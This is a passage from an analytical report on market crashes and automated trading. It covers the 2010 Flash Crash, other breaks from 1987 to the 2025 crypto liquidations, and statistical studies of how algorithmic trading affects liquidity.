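The loop also needs time to raise volume, because it repeats only once a minute. With k at 10, volume would have grown to 7.7 times B in the 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. Nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon, and frightened investors would have raised the volume even without any algorithm. FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* gives CFTC staff figures that put E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 at ten times the average. The formula can't determine how much of that increase came from the loop.

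Trading volume, however, clearly determined the speed of the sale. On the three preceding days, an average of about 5,900 E-mini contracts traded per minute. At that pace, the same instruction would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts.

Enough buyers can absorb faster selling without a fall in price, but the loop operated in a thin market while high-frequency traders were also selling, so the price fell. A price limit would have stopped the algorithm's own sales during the fall, whatever the trading volume. The regulators' first lesson was that automated execution of a large order can trigger extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price.

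### What the account records show

The exchange records every trade and the accounts on both sides. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed the E-mini records from 3 to 6 May. Traders in this market don't have to register as market makers or high-frequency traders, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" first identifies intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day without building up a position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day net position had to average no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and its minute-to-minute position could typically differ from that final position by no more than 0.5 per cent of the volume. The paper classifies the 16 qualifying accounts with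 the most trades as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May however they traded that day, because removing intermediaries that got stuck with large positions in the crash would have made the group's positions look smaller than they were.

The researchers classified the remaining accounts separately for each day. Fundamental Buyers and Sellers, probably institutions with longer horizons, were accounts whose net purchases or sales were at least 15 per cent of their own trading volume. Small Traders traded fewer than ten contracts. The rest, including many likely arbitrageurs, were Opportunistic Traders.

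| Type of trader | Accounts, 3–5 May (daily average) | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 15 | 34.2% | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 189 | 10.5% | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,013 | 11.9% | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,088 | 12.1% | 1,276 | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 3,504 | 30.8% | 5,808 | 40.1% |
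| Small Traders | 6,065 | 0.5% | 6,880 | 0.3% |

On ordinary days, some 15 High Frequency Traders did a third of the trading, but they never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or before. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes when prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess, probably because they could offset the futures by selling shares.

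Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the intermediaries behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. Outside the crash, High Frequency Traders traded in the same direction as price moves, while Market Makers traded against them. When the price fell by one tick (a quarter of an index point), High Frequency Traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second and Market Makers bought about 15.

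While prices fell on 6 May, the Market Makers' buying in the same second shrank from 15 contracts per tick to about one. They seem to have responded later than usual. The researchers found no significant change for the High Frequency Traders, but this is weak evidence that their behaviour stayed the same, because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds. The margin of error allows for a same-second reaction anywhere from about 40 per cent weaker than normal to 50 per cent stronger.

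Programs can make a crash worse without changing their behaviour. High Frequency Traders are good at taking the last few orders at a price just before it moves. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34 per cent of all selling that hit waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped. On the day of the crash, the figures were 26 and 39 per cent. A slower seller finds those buy orders gone and has to accept the next price down, which may be much lower when few buy orders remain.

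Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues became more cautious over time about blaming high-frequency traders for the crash. In an early draft (2011), they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their responses to the selling. In a May 2014 draft, they wrote that the traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The 2017 article leaves out this verdict. It reports how holdings and prices moved together, and states that it draws no conclusions about cause because holdings and prices affect each other.

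This is a problem for anyone who tests trading software, including AI agents. An inspector who studied the 16 accounts on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as on 6 May, the day of the crash. The difference was that other traders were selling more and fewer were buying.

### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, answered the official report within a day. It argued that the fund's sale was a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and was too small and too well spread to deserve the blame. In the three and a half minutes before the price hit bottom, the steepest part of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of the volume sold. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

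CME Group had an interest in defending itself, since the crash began on its exchange and its statement also defends the exchange's controls. But its figures agree with those of the regulators, who reported that the fund sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 afterwards.

The 5 per cent figure is less informative than it looks. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell whenever trading sped up. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, it sold only 4.5 per cent of the current volume. Total volume also counts the same contract each time it changed hands in the hot-potato trading. The fund accounted for about 40 per cent of the net sales by all fundamental sellers from 2:32 to 2:45, which came to more than 80,000 contracts.

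The sales during the recovery are stronger evidence against blaming the fund alone. It sold about 2,700 contracts a minute while the price was falling, then sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, at around 7,000 a minute, while the price rose. The program followed the same rule throughout, but its faster selling no longer pushed the market down because buyers had returned. Its selling therefore cannot have been sufficient to cause the fall, though it may have been necessary.

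There is also a dispute about how the program sold. The market-data firm Nanex argues that the fund never submitted orders that traded immediately with waiting buyers. If so, it only offered contracts for others to take, which pushes a price down much less directly. Menkveld and Yueshen's 2016 study of the fund's trades, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

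### One-sided trading and broken links

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) look for the cause earlier in the day. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise their account, "order-flow toxicity" was abnormally high for hours before the crash. Order flow is toxic when market makers are trading mostly with people who know more than they do, which gives them a reason to withdraw. Nobody can observe what traders know, so the economists estimate toxicity from how one-sided the trading is. If sellers initiate the trades for 800 contracts in a batch of 1,000 and buyers initiate the rest, the imbalance is 60 per cent. Their measure, VPIN, averages these imbalances over recent batches of equal volume.

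If they are right, the market makers had reason to leave before the fund sold anything, and an exchange could have seen trouble coming. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, VPIN peaked after the crash and appeared to predict turbulence mainly because it rises mechanically with trading activity. This undermines VPIN as a warning signal, but the simpler observation that buy orders in the E-mini had more than halved by 2:30 doesn't depend on VPIN.

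Arbitrageurs normally buy E-mini futures from sellers and sell SPY to buyers, so demand for SPY helps absorb selling in the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery, leaving only buyers in the E-mini market to absorb the selling. The regulators' account partly fits this explanation, since they found arbitrageurs active until about 2:45 and suggested that prices then moved too fast for them.

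A perfect link between the E-mini and SPY markets would have helped only a little when the E-mini hit its low at 2:45:28. The buy orders left in SPY at that moment totaled about 600,000 shares, equivalent to 1,200 E-mini contracts. Adding them would have roughly doubled the E-mini's remaining buy orders, to about as many contracts as the fund had been selling each minute. A link that held in the preceding minutes could have helped more, by attracting buyers before most buy orders were gone.

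The evidence on market fragmentation is more direct for individual securities. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Madhavan (2012) of exchange-traded funds, which accounted for a disproportionate share of the cancelled trades. The funds that fell to stub-quote prices tended to be those whose trading was most scattered across venues.

### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

On 21 April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts, including spoofing, against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. Just before the crash, Sarao had placed E-mini sell orders worth about $200 million. Using commercial trading software that he had adapted for the purpose, he replaced or modified them 19,000 times and then cancelled them. The CFTC held him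 at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

An order that never trades can still move a price if other traders believe it is genuine. They see many contracts for sale, conclude that the price is likely to fall, and lower or withdraw their bids. The traders in Gennotte and Leland's model make a similar mistake when they take automatic selling for bad news, but here the deception was deliberate.

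In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. The plea established that he spoofed, but no trial tested how much his orders contributed to the crash. His orders were worth about a tenth of what the fund had sold by 2:45. According to the authorities, he had been manipulating the market since 2009, but the E-mini had not collapsed on the other days.

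The summary of the 2010 inquiry does not mention spoofing, and the account-level study cannot show it. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of completed trades only, so their data did not include cancelled orders. To measure Sarao's effect, a researcher would need every order and cancellation, and would still have to work out which bids other traders withdrew because of him.

### What remains a counterfactual

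The regulators, the exchange and the academic researchers largely agree on the sequence of events and the main quantities. Buy orders were already scarce when the fund began to sell. High-frequency traders bought at first, then sold, and could not have held more than a few thousand contracts. The E-mini recovered after the five-second halt, while some shares went on falling because the firms that usually bought them had reduced or stopped their buying. The accounts agree partly because they share evidence: the official account of the E-mini drew on an early version of the work by Kirilenko and colleagues.

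The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel that advised the regulators after the crash, acknowledged that "different observers place different weights" on the many factors involved. Giving a factor a weight implies a claim about what would have happened that afternoon if that factor alone had been different.

The trading records don't settle how much the fund contributed to the crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought, and the fund sold 35,000. Subtracting the fund's sales removes the gap, but the other traders would not have traded the same amounts without the fund, because some of the buyers bought only after the price had fallen, and some of the other sellers sold for the same reason. The fund's earlier sale of the same size doesn't settle the question either. That sale was slower, took account of price and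 took place on a different day, and two sales are not enough to show which of these differences mattered.

The high-frequency traders could hardly have absorbed the selling by themselves. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. If the high-frequency traders had bought that many and kept them, they would have covered about a fifth of the 30,000-contract gap, which could have softened the fall and perhaps delayed it. The 2,000 contracts they sold may still have had a large effect, because they sold them when few buyers were left.

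The trading halt is the most common explanation for why the crash ended, and the timing supports it. But by then the price was more than 5 per cent lower than at 2:41, and bargain hunters might have arrived in the next few seconds anyway. There was no second E-mini market without a halt for comparison. Researchers can simulate the afternoon without the seller or the halt, but when the simulated buyers return depends on the designers' assumptions.

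## Case reports of other market breaks, 1987 to 2025

The Flash Crash hit the markets for US shares and share futures on a single afternoon. Other breaks between 1987 and 2025 hit hedge funds, government bonds, sterling and cryptocurrencies, and took from minutes to days. Most followed recent growth in some kind of trading, but investigators could rarely show how much that trading had contributed.

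### October 1987: selling by formula

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. It had fallen 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash, long before computers could trade. A task force appointed by President Reagan and led by the banker Nicholas Brady put much of the blame for the 1987 crash on portfolio insurers, most of whom sold share futures instead of shares.

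The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that assets under portfolio insurance had more than quadrupled during 1987 and stood at $60 billion to $90 billion. This growth had helped push prices up before the crash, because pension funds that felt insured put more of their money into shares. A typical formula required a fund to sell over 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall.

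The decline began on Wednesday 14 October 1987, after news of a larger trade deficit than investors expected and a tax bill aimed at corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 per cent. The portfolio insurers' formulas, applied to $60 billion of assets, required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that about $8 billion of sales remained, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

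On Monday the insurers sold futures worth $4 billion, over 40 per cent of the volume excluding the exchange's own floor traders. Index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the share market, as happened again in 2010. But shares fell fastest after this link had broken. From about 2 p.m. the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system was running so late that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. Without their buying, futures became so much cheaper than shares that potential share buyers held back. The Dow fell 508 points that day, almost 300 of them in the last hour and a quarter.

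At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in S&P 500 futures, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., and the Dow lost almost 100 points in the next half hour. The Dow began a lasting recovery around 2 p.m., when a series of large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The earlier rise and fall fit the view that the insurers' selling was driving the market, but they don't prove it, because rumours about the exchanges and earlier buyback announcements were circulating in the same hours.

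The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Any one insurer could safely assume it would find buyers for its futures, but not if all the insurers sold on the same day.

The portfolio insurers also sold far less than their formulas called for. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) records that many firms abandoned their plans or cut their planned sales. People therefore slowed the feedback loop, but an AI agent that trades without human approval has no such check unless its designer builds one in.

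The CFTC staff rejected the theory that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage had driven prices down by repeatedly triggering each other. The insurers' heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices. Index arbitrage accounted for nearly 38 million of the more than 600 million shares traded in New York on 19 October 1987, or about 6 per cent. In the first half hour, a single group of mutual funds sold almost three times as much as the arbitrageurs did. Prices also failed to recover after the arbitrage stopped, and a week later the Dow was only 55 points higher. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

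Two of these arguments are weaker than they look. If other traders sell because they expect the insurers to sell, the worst falls need not coincide with the insurers' orders. In Ozsoylev's version of the Gennotte and Leland model, the price stays low after a crash, so the lack of a recovery doesn't rule out automatic selling as the cause. The mutual fund sales are stronger evidence, because they had nothing to do with futures. In *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), Congress's auditors at the GAO attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Nobody has established how far shares would have fallen without portfolio insurance.

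### August 2007: the same shares in many portfolios

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at 5 to 30 per cent. Yet on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when many of these funds were losing heavily, the overall share market moved little. Nearly all the funds picked shares by computer model and were "market neutral". They bought some shares and sold an equal value of others short (they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply), so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

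Suppose two such funds own share A and have sold share B short. The first fund needs cash, so it sells A and buys back B. A falls, B rises, and the second fund loses on both. If its risk rules require it to reduce its positions, it makes the same two trades, which cause losses at a third fund. A share index hardly moves, because the purchases offset the sales.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that forced trading caused the losses at quantitative funds that month. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to the gap. The strategy lost heavily in the same week as the funds. Much of the loss reversed on Friday 10 August, which suggests that prices had moved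 because of forced trading rather than a change in the companies' prospects. Many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the rebound.

The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier hedge fund crisis. Since then, more people had started using it. Investors had put large sums into similar funds, competition had cut their profits, and managers had borrowed more to keep returns up. Someone who tested the strategy alone on older data would have found it safe.

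In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transaction data to date two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and one from the opening to 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also inferred that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August. It is still unknown who sold first, or why. A large owner may have had to sell shares to raise cash after an unrelated loss on mortgage investments. Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses tentative and warned that they might be "far off the mark".

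If they are right, this is the closest historical parallel to many agents running on one model. The managers ended up with the same holdings without needing to communicate, because they used similar methods on similar data.

### Knight Capital: a large error that did not spread

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update went live at the US brokerage firm Knight Capital. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's order router sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Automatic emails had pointed to the error before the market opened, but the SEC found that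 nobody at Knight acted on them. The firm also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight's mistake was a fault at one firm rather than a systemic failure, because most of the damage would have remained if nobody else had reacted. The mistake was big enough to matter. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, according to Courthouse News, not much less than the $4.1 billion of futures that the mutual fund company sold on the day of the Flash Crash. But the fund sold only one type of futures contract, when traders were nervous and buyers were few. Knight's orders were spread over many stocks, and no large group of traders had rules that made them copy Knight. One case can't show which of these differences protected the market.

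### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016: no clear trigger

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds jumped and then fell back. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when its price rises, moved within a range of 37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) but closed only 6 below its opening level, according to Proskauer's *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause*. The sharpest swing took 12 minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) reports that larger moves had occurred on only three days since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

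Staff from five US authorities investigated that day's trading in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). The report studied principal trading firms, newcomers that trade with their own money, mostly by computer. According to the report, as quoted in FIA's *Red October*, these firms had come to supply "the vast majority of market depth" in the electronic order books for the main Treasury securities and futures.

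During the swing, both the trading firms and the banks reduced their risk, and the orders waiting in the book shrank, according to the New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview*. The banks pulled back further, making few offers or none for six minutes, Treasury & Risk reported, while high-speed firms often ended up on both sides of the same trade. Such trades inflated the recorded volume, as hot-potato trading did in 2010. Worries about the world economy and Ebola may have made investors overreact to that morning's economic data, but the investigators found no single cause and left unclear why the price turned when it did.

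Sterling fell about 9 per cent against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016 and recovered most of the loss within minutes. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave most weight to the time of day and to trades triggered mechanically by the fall. Few people trade sterling in the early Asian morning, so a large sale finds few buyers.

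Option hedging was one of the mechanisms that amplified the pound's fall. A bank that has sold a client the right to sell pounds at a fixed price loses money if the pound drops, so it protects itself by selling more pounds as the price falls. Portfolio insurers followed the same rule in 1987. Stop-loss orders added more sales, and staff with little experience of the trading algorithms seem to have made the fall worse, according to the BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says*.

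During the 2016 sterling flash crash, both people and programs withdrew from the market, as Chris Salmon of the Bank of England explained in a speech (Salmon (2017), in *Market Functioning*). A later Bank of England paper compared price moves with trading volumes and found the last stages of the fall abnormal, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*. One would expect this if the lack of buyers mattered more in those stages than the selling did.

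Nobody identified the first seller's motive. According to The Independent, the BIS investigators had no "hard evidence" of a typing error but could not rule one out. They thought that such events were becoming more frequent as markets became faster and more automated. They may be right, but better records also make short disturbances easier to find, and a list of disturbances cannot show whether they became more frequent or only easier to detect. Banks and human traders also withdrew in both episodes, so the loss of buyers is not a problem specific to software.

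### August 2015: over a thousand trading halts

An exchange-traded fund holds a portfolio of assets, often shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. US exchange-traded funds and similar products grew from $237 billion in 2004 to over $2 trillion in 2015, according to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*. Arbitrageurs normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its portfolio, but to do this they need to know what the portfolio is worth.

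On Monday 24 August 2015, after a global sell-off linked to fears about China, the S&P 500 fund SPY was more than 5 per cent below Friday's close before the share market opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) also reports that E-mini futures had fallen to their 5 per cent limit and could go no lower. Many of the signals traders use to price a fund were therefore missing or out of date when trading began.

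The trading halts that regulators had introduced after 2010 were then triggered repeatedly. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts and attributes them all to 327 exchange-traded products. That total probably includes ordinary shares as well, because an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* gives exchange-traded products more than 1,000 halts, or about 85 per cent of the day's total. On those figures, the 327 products each stopped trading more than three times on average. Each halt lasts at least five minutes, so the average product was halted for more than 15 minutes.

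Whether this helped is disputed. In *US Equity Market Structure*, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) called the day the first real test of the reforms and pointed out that the market worked for most of the day, at record volumes. They worked for BlackRock, which sells such funds, but they too described a disorderly first hour. The SEC's chair told investors that some funds traded far below the value of their assets. According to The Trade, the SEC's study found that trading rules and the way the exchanges opened worsened the volatility.

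Halting one security can make another harder to price. If a fifth of the shares a fund holds are not trading, traders can't tell exactly what the fund is worth, and careful ones will bid less for it or not bid at all. The fund's price then falls until it triggers a halt in the fund too. Something similar happened on 19 October 1987. Many shares opened late, so the published index still used Friday's prices for them. Arbitrageurs saw what looked like a record gap between shares and futures, sold shares to profit from it, and got less for them than they expected.

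The five-second halt in the Flash Crash stopped all trading in one contract at once, whereas in 2015 hundreds of halts began and ended at different times in securities whose prices depend on each other. This may explain why the results differed, but a simple comparison of halted securities with the rest can't test that, because the halts occurred in the securities whose prices were already moving most. The SEC later commissioned a study of the effects on linked options and futures, *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), and SEC economists treated the analysis as exploratory.

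### October 2025: forced sales in crypto markets

Much cryptocurrency trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader who deposits $1,000 might hold a position of $10,000, and a 10 per cent fall then wipes out the deposit. To stay solvent, the exchange has to close the position before the loss exceeds the deposit, as Tarun Chitra explains in *Autodeleveraging* (2025). This is called liquidation, and the exchange's software does it automatically, often before the trader can react.

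On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14 per cent from that day's high, and a smaller coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. CoinShares put the liquidations at $19 billion. *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, by the data firm Amberdata, counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70 per cent of it within 40 minutes. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference because Binance no longer publishes its individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out.

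The exchange Hyperliquid does publish every forced trade. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used these records to measure how strongly forced sales caused further forced sales. This measure, the branching ratio, corresponds to fg in the toy market, where the tipping point was 1.

In the worst half hour, from 20:50 UTC, each 1 per cent fall in the price forced about $59 million of sales onto the order book, which lowered the price by roughly another 0.2 per cent. At that ratio of about 0.2, forced sales enlarge an initial shock by only a quarter in total. Some 88 per cent of the forced sales that reached the book after the crash began came in that half hour. The crash looks more like one large shock that hit many weak positions at once than a long chain reaction.

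The ratio was low partly because most forced sales never reached the order book. Hyperliquid's backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions directly, absorbed 63 per cent of the forced selling. In the worst minute, the software liquidated $641 million of positions, of which only $64 million went to the book. If all the forced sales had gone to the book with the same price impact per dollar, the ratio would have been around 0.5 and the initial shock would have roughly doubled.

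When a backstop is not enough, an exchange can close traders' winning positions, a step called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions that Hyperliquid closed this way across 75 coins, in waves a few minutes apart. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* argues that this mechanism, together with high leverage, turned the sell-off into a spiral. Garcia Seuma thinks the exchange's safeguards dampened it. Both could be right, because closing a winning position adds no sale to Hyperliquid's order book, but if the position was a hedge, its owner may then have to sell on another exchange.

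That possibility is the main weakness of the low estimate, which comes from one exchange and one crash, in a preprint by a single researcher. Exchanges affect each other through the price they share, and Garcia Seuma accepts that feedback across the whole system may have been stronger. On Hyperliquid, the crash ended after traders' open positions had shrunk by 45 to 70 per cent, which left much less to liquidate. The reasons for the crash's severity are still disputed. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from the law-firm publication SKrypto, lists a deliberate attack, a systemic failure, excessive leverage and unregulated market makers as possible causes.

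Leverage and automation had different effects in this crash because leverage determines how much a trader must sell at each price, while automation affects how soon the sale happens. A broker who phones a client for more collateral may end up selling the same position a day later than an automated system would, which gives new buyers time to arrive. In the toy market, leverage raises fg and automation shortens each round of selling.

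The older episodes partly separate the effects of debt and software. In 1987 pension funds sold because a formula required it, with no lender forcing them to. In 2007 computers chose the shares, but debt probably forced the first sale. In 2025 debt and software acted together, and there was no similar market with slow liquidations for comparison. Across seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025, Garcia Seuma found that the amount of leverage beforehand and the fragility of the order book did not predict how bad the crash would be, either separately or together. In all seven, the same amount of selling moved the price further than usual once the crash was under way.

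Hyperliquid's liquidation rules are public and deterministic, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). In principle, anyone could work out in advance which positions the software would close at a given price.

### What failures alone cannot show

These case reports cover only markets where something went wrong. Principal trading firms also supplied most of the waiting orders in Treasuries on the many days when nothing happened, and exchange-traded funds grew for a decade before the break in August 2015. A regulator therefore can't use case reports to estimate how often a change in who trades does no harm.

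Garcia Seuma tried to fill this gap for crypto markets by comparing the seven crashes with falls of similar depth that did not turn into crashes. If feedback builds up before a crash, the branching ratio should have been higher before the crashes than before the other falls. It was above the typical level of the comparison cases in only four of the seven crashes, which could easily happen by chance. Someone who looked only at the crashes could easily have mistaken a rising ratio for a warning sign.

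| Episode | Change in who traded | Trigger | Amplifier | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987, US shares | Portfolio insurance more than quadrupled in a year | Trade deficit, takeover tax bill | Formula selling, others selling ahead of it, broken link between futures and shares | Four trading days, with 22.6% lost on the last |
| August 2007, market-neutral funds | More money and borrowing in similar computer-driven funds | Probably a forced sale by one or more large funds | Overlapping holdings, funds cutting positions | Days |
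| August 2012, Knight Capital | No relevant change known | Faulty software at one firm | None known outside the firm | 45 minutes |
| October 2014, US Treasuries | Principal trading firms supplied most waiting orders | None identified | Banks and trading firms both pulled back | 12 minutes |
| August 2015, US shares and funds | Exchange-traded products grew from $237 billion to over $2 trillion in 11 years | Global sell-off over China | Missing prices at the opening, repeated halts | About an hour |
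| October 2016, sterling | Currency trading became faster and more automated | None identified | Quiet hour, option hedging, stop-loss orders | Minutes |
| October 2025, cryptocurrencies | Leveraged traders on exchanges with automatic liquidation; growth not measured | Tariff announcement | Forced sales, fewer buyers | 30 to 40 minutes for most forced sales |

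## Statistical studies of automated trading in normal and stressed markets

Statistical studies use ordinary trading records, including those from the many days when nothing went wrong. They have produced seemingly contradictory claims about high-frequency trading, which Tsvetkova and colleagues say improves liquidity and makes prices better informed but also causes price spikes and crashes.

Both claims can be true, because a few bad minutes barely change an annual average. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, or about 98,000 minutes a year. Suppose automation narrows the spread on a share from 5 to 4 basis points of its price, except in ten minutes of the year, when the spread widens to 500. The average for the year is still only 4.05 basis points, 19 per cent lower than before. A study of averages would correctly find that the market had improved, even though anyone who had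 to sell in those ten minutes faced a spread 100 times as wide as before automation. Researchers therefore have to identify stressed periods and measure them separately.

### Isolating the effect of automation

Spreads may be narrow where algorithms are active simply because trading firms prefer shares that are already easy to trade.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008; journal version 2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used the number of electronic messages per dollar traded as a stand-in for algorithmic trading, because the New York Stock Exchange's records did not show which orders came from programs. For the largest companies, this rose from one message per $7,000 in early 2001 to one per $1,100 at the end of 2005. A given share tended to have narrower spreads in months with more algorithmic trading, but wider spreads once the economists removed changes common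 to the whole market.

To establish cause, the economists needed an outside change that reached some shares before others. The exchange provided one in 2003 when it introduced autoquote, software that published changes to the best bid and ask whenever the order book changed. Clerks on the trading floor had previously typed in most of these changes by hand, so autoquote gave algorithms much faster information. Six large shares got the software on 29 January, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. During the rollout, the economists could compare shares that had autoquote with shares that did not yet have it. Any news that moved the whole market affected both groups.

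Message traffic in the most active shares rose by about 50 per cent. For the largest fifth of companies, half the bid-ask spread, which averaged 5.31 basis points over 2001 to 2005, narrowed by 0.50 basis points. Fewer shares were available at the best price, but the economists calculated that even large orders became cheaper overall. They found no reliable effect for the smallest companies, perhaps because most of them got autoquote on the same day, which left little to compare.

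Spreads narrowed because traders with waiting orders lost less money to people with newer information. Someone who offers shares at $1.53 and then looks away will lose money if good news arrives, because a faster trader will buy at the old price. An algorithm can cancel the offer in time, so it can quote a narrower spread. It can also remove its orders in a crash faster than any person could. Hendershott and colleagues acknowledged that the market was fairly quiet during the rollout, and that algorithmic traders might switch off their machines in a plunge, much as some Nasdaq market makers refused to answer their phones in 1987. Their result is strong evidence about large companies' shares in calm months, but provides little evidence about a crash.

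Bad weather is a second outside change that affects automated trading, because it disrupts the microwave links that the fastest traders use to send data between Chicago and New York. Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, found that liquidity improved and volatility fell when these traders lost their speed advantage. This is compatible with the Autoquote result, because Autoquote increased the amount of algorithmic trading, whereas the weather reduced the advantage of some traders over others. Automation can therefore benefit a market even if a race to be fastest harms it.

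### Currency algorithms that acted alike

Some currency trading records show whether a person or a computer was on each side of a trade, so researchers can use them to test whether it matters that algorithms behave alike. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2012) used such records for trading between the dollar, the euro and the yen from September 2003 to December 2007.

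Trade records that show whether each side was a computer or a person can reveal whether computers are behaving similarly. If computers make half of all purchases and half of all sales, and act independently, about a quarter of trades should be between two computers. If the computers all want to buy at the same moment, they will rarely trade with each other, because every trade needs a seller.

In the published version, Chaboud and colleagues report that the algorithms' strategies seemed to be highly correlated. In terms of the earlier theory, the market had fewer independent traders than programs. The correlation did not appear to make the market work worse, "at least not on average".

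Prices became more efficient by two measures. The first was how often traders could make a riskless profit from inconsistent exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.20 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 132 yen. Anyone who can buy one for 131.9 yen can exchange it for dollars, then the dollars for yen, and keep 0.1 yen. Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithmic trading made such opportunities rarer, mainly because computers traded against the mispriced offers. The second measure, how well one very short-term price change predicted the next, also fell.

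In the currency study, similar behaviour helped the market, because programs that all look for the same mispricing push the price towards its proper level. The study shows that similar behaviour alone is not enough to damage a market, but its data end before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis and almost nine years before the sterling flash crash.

### Who buys when a price jumps

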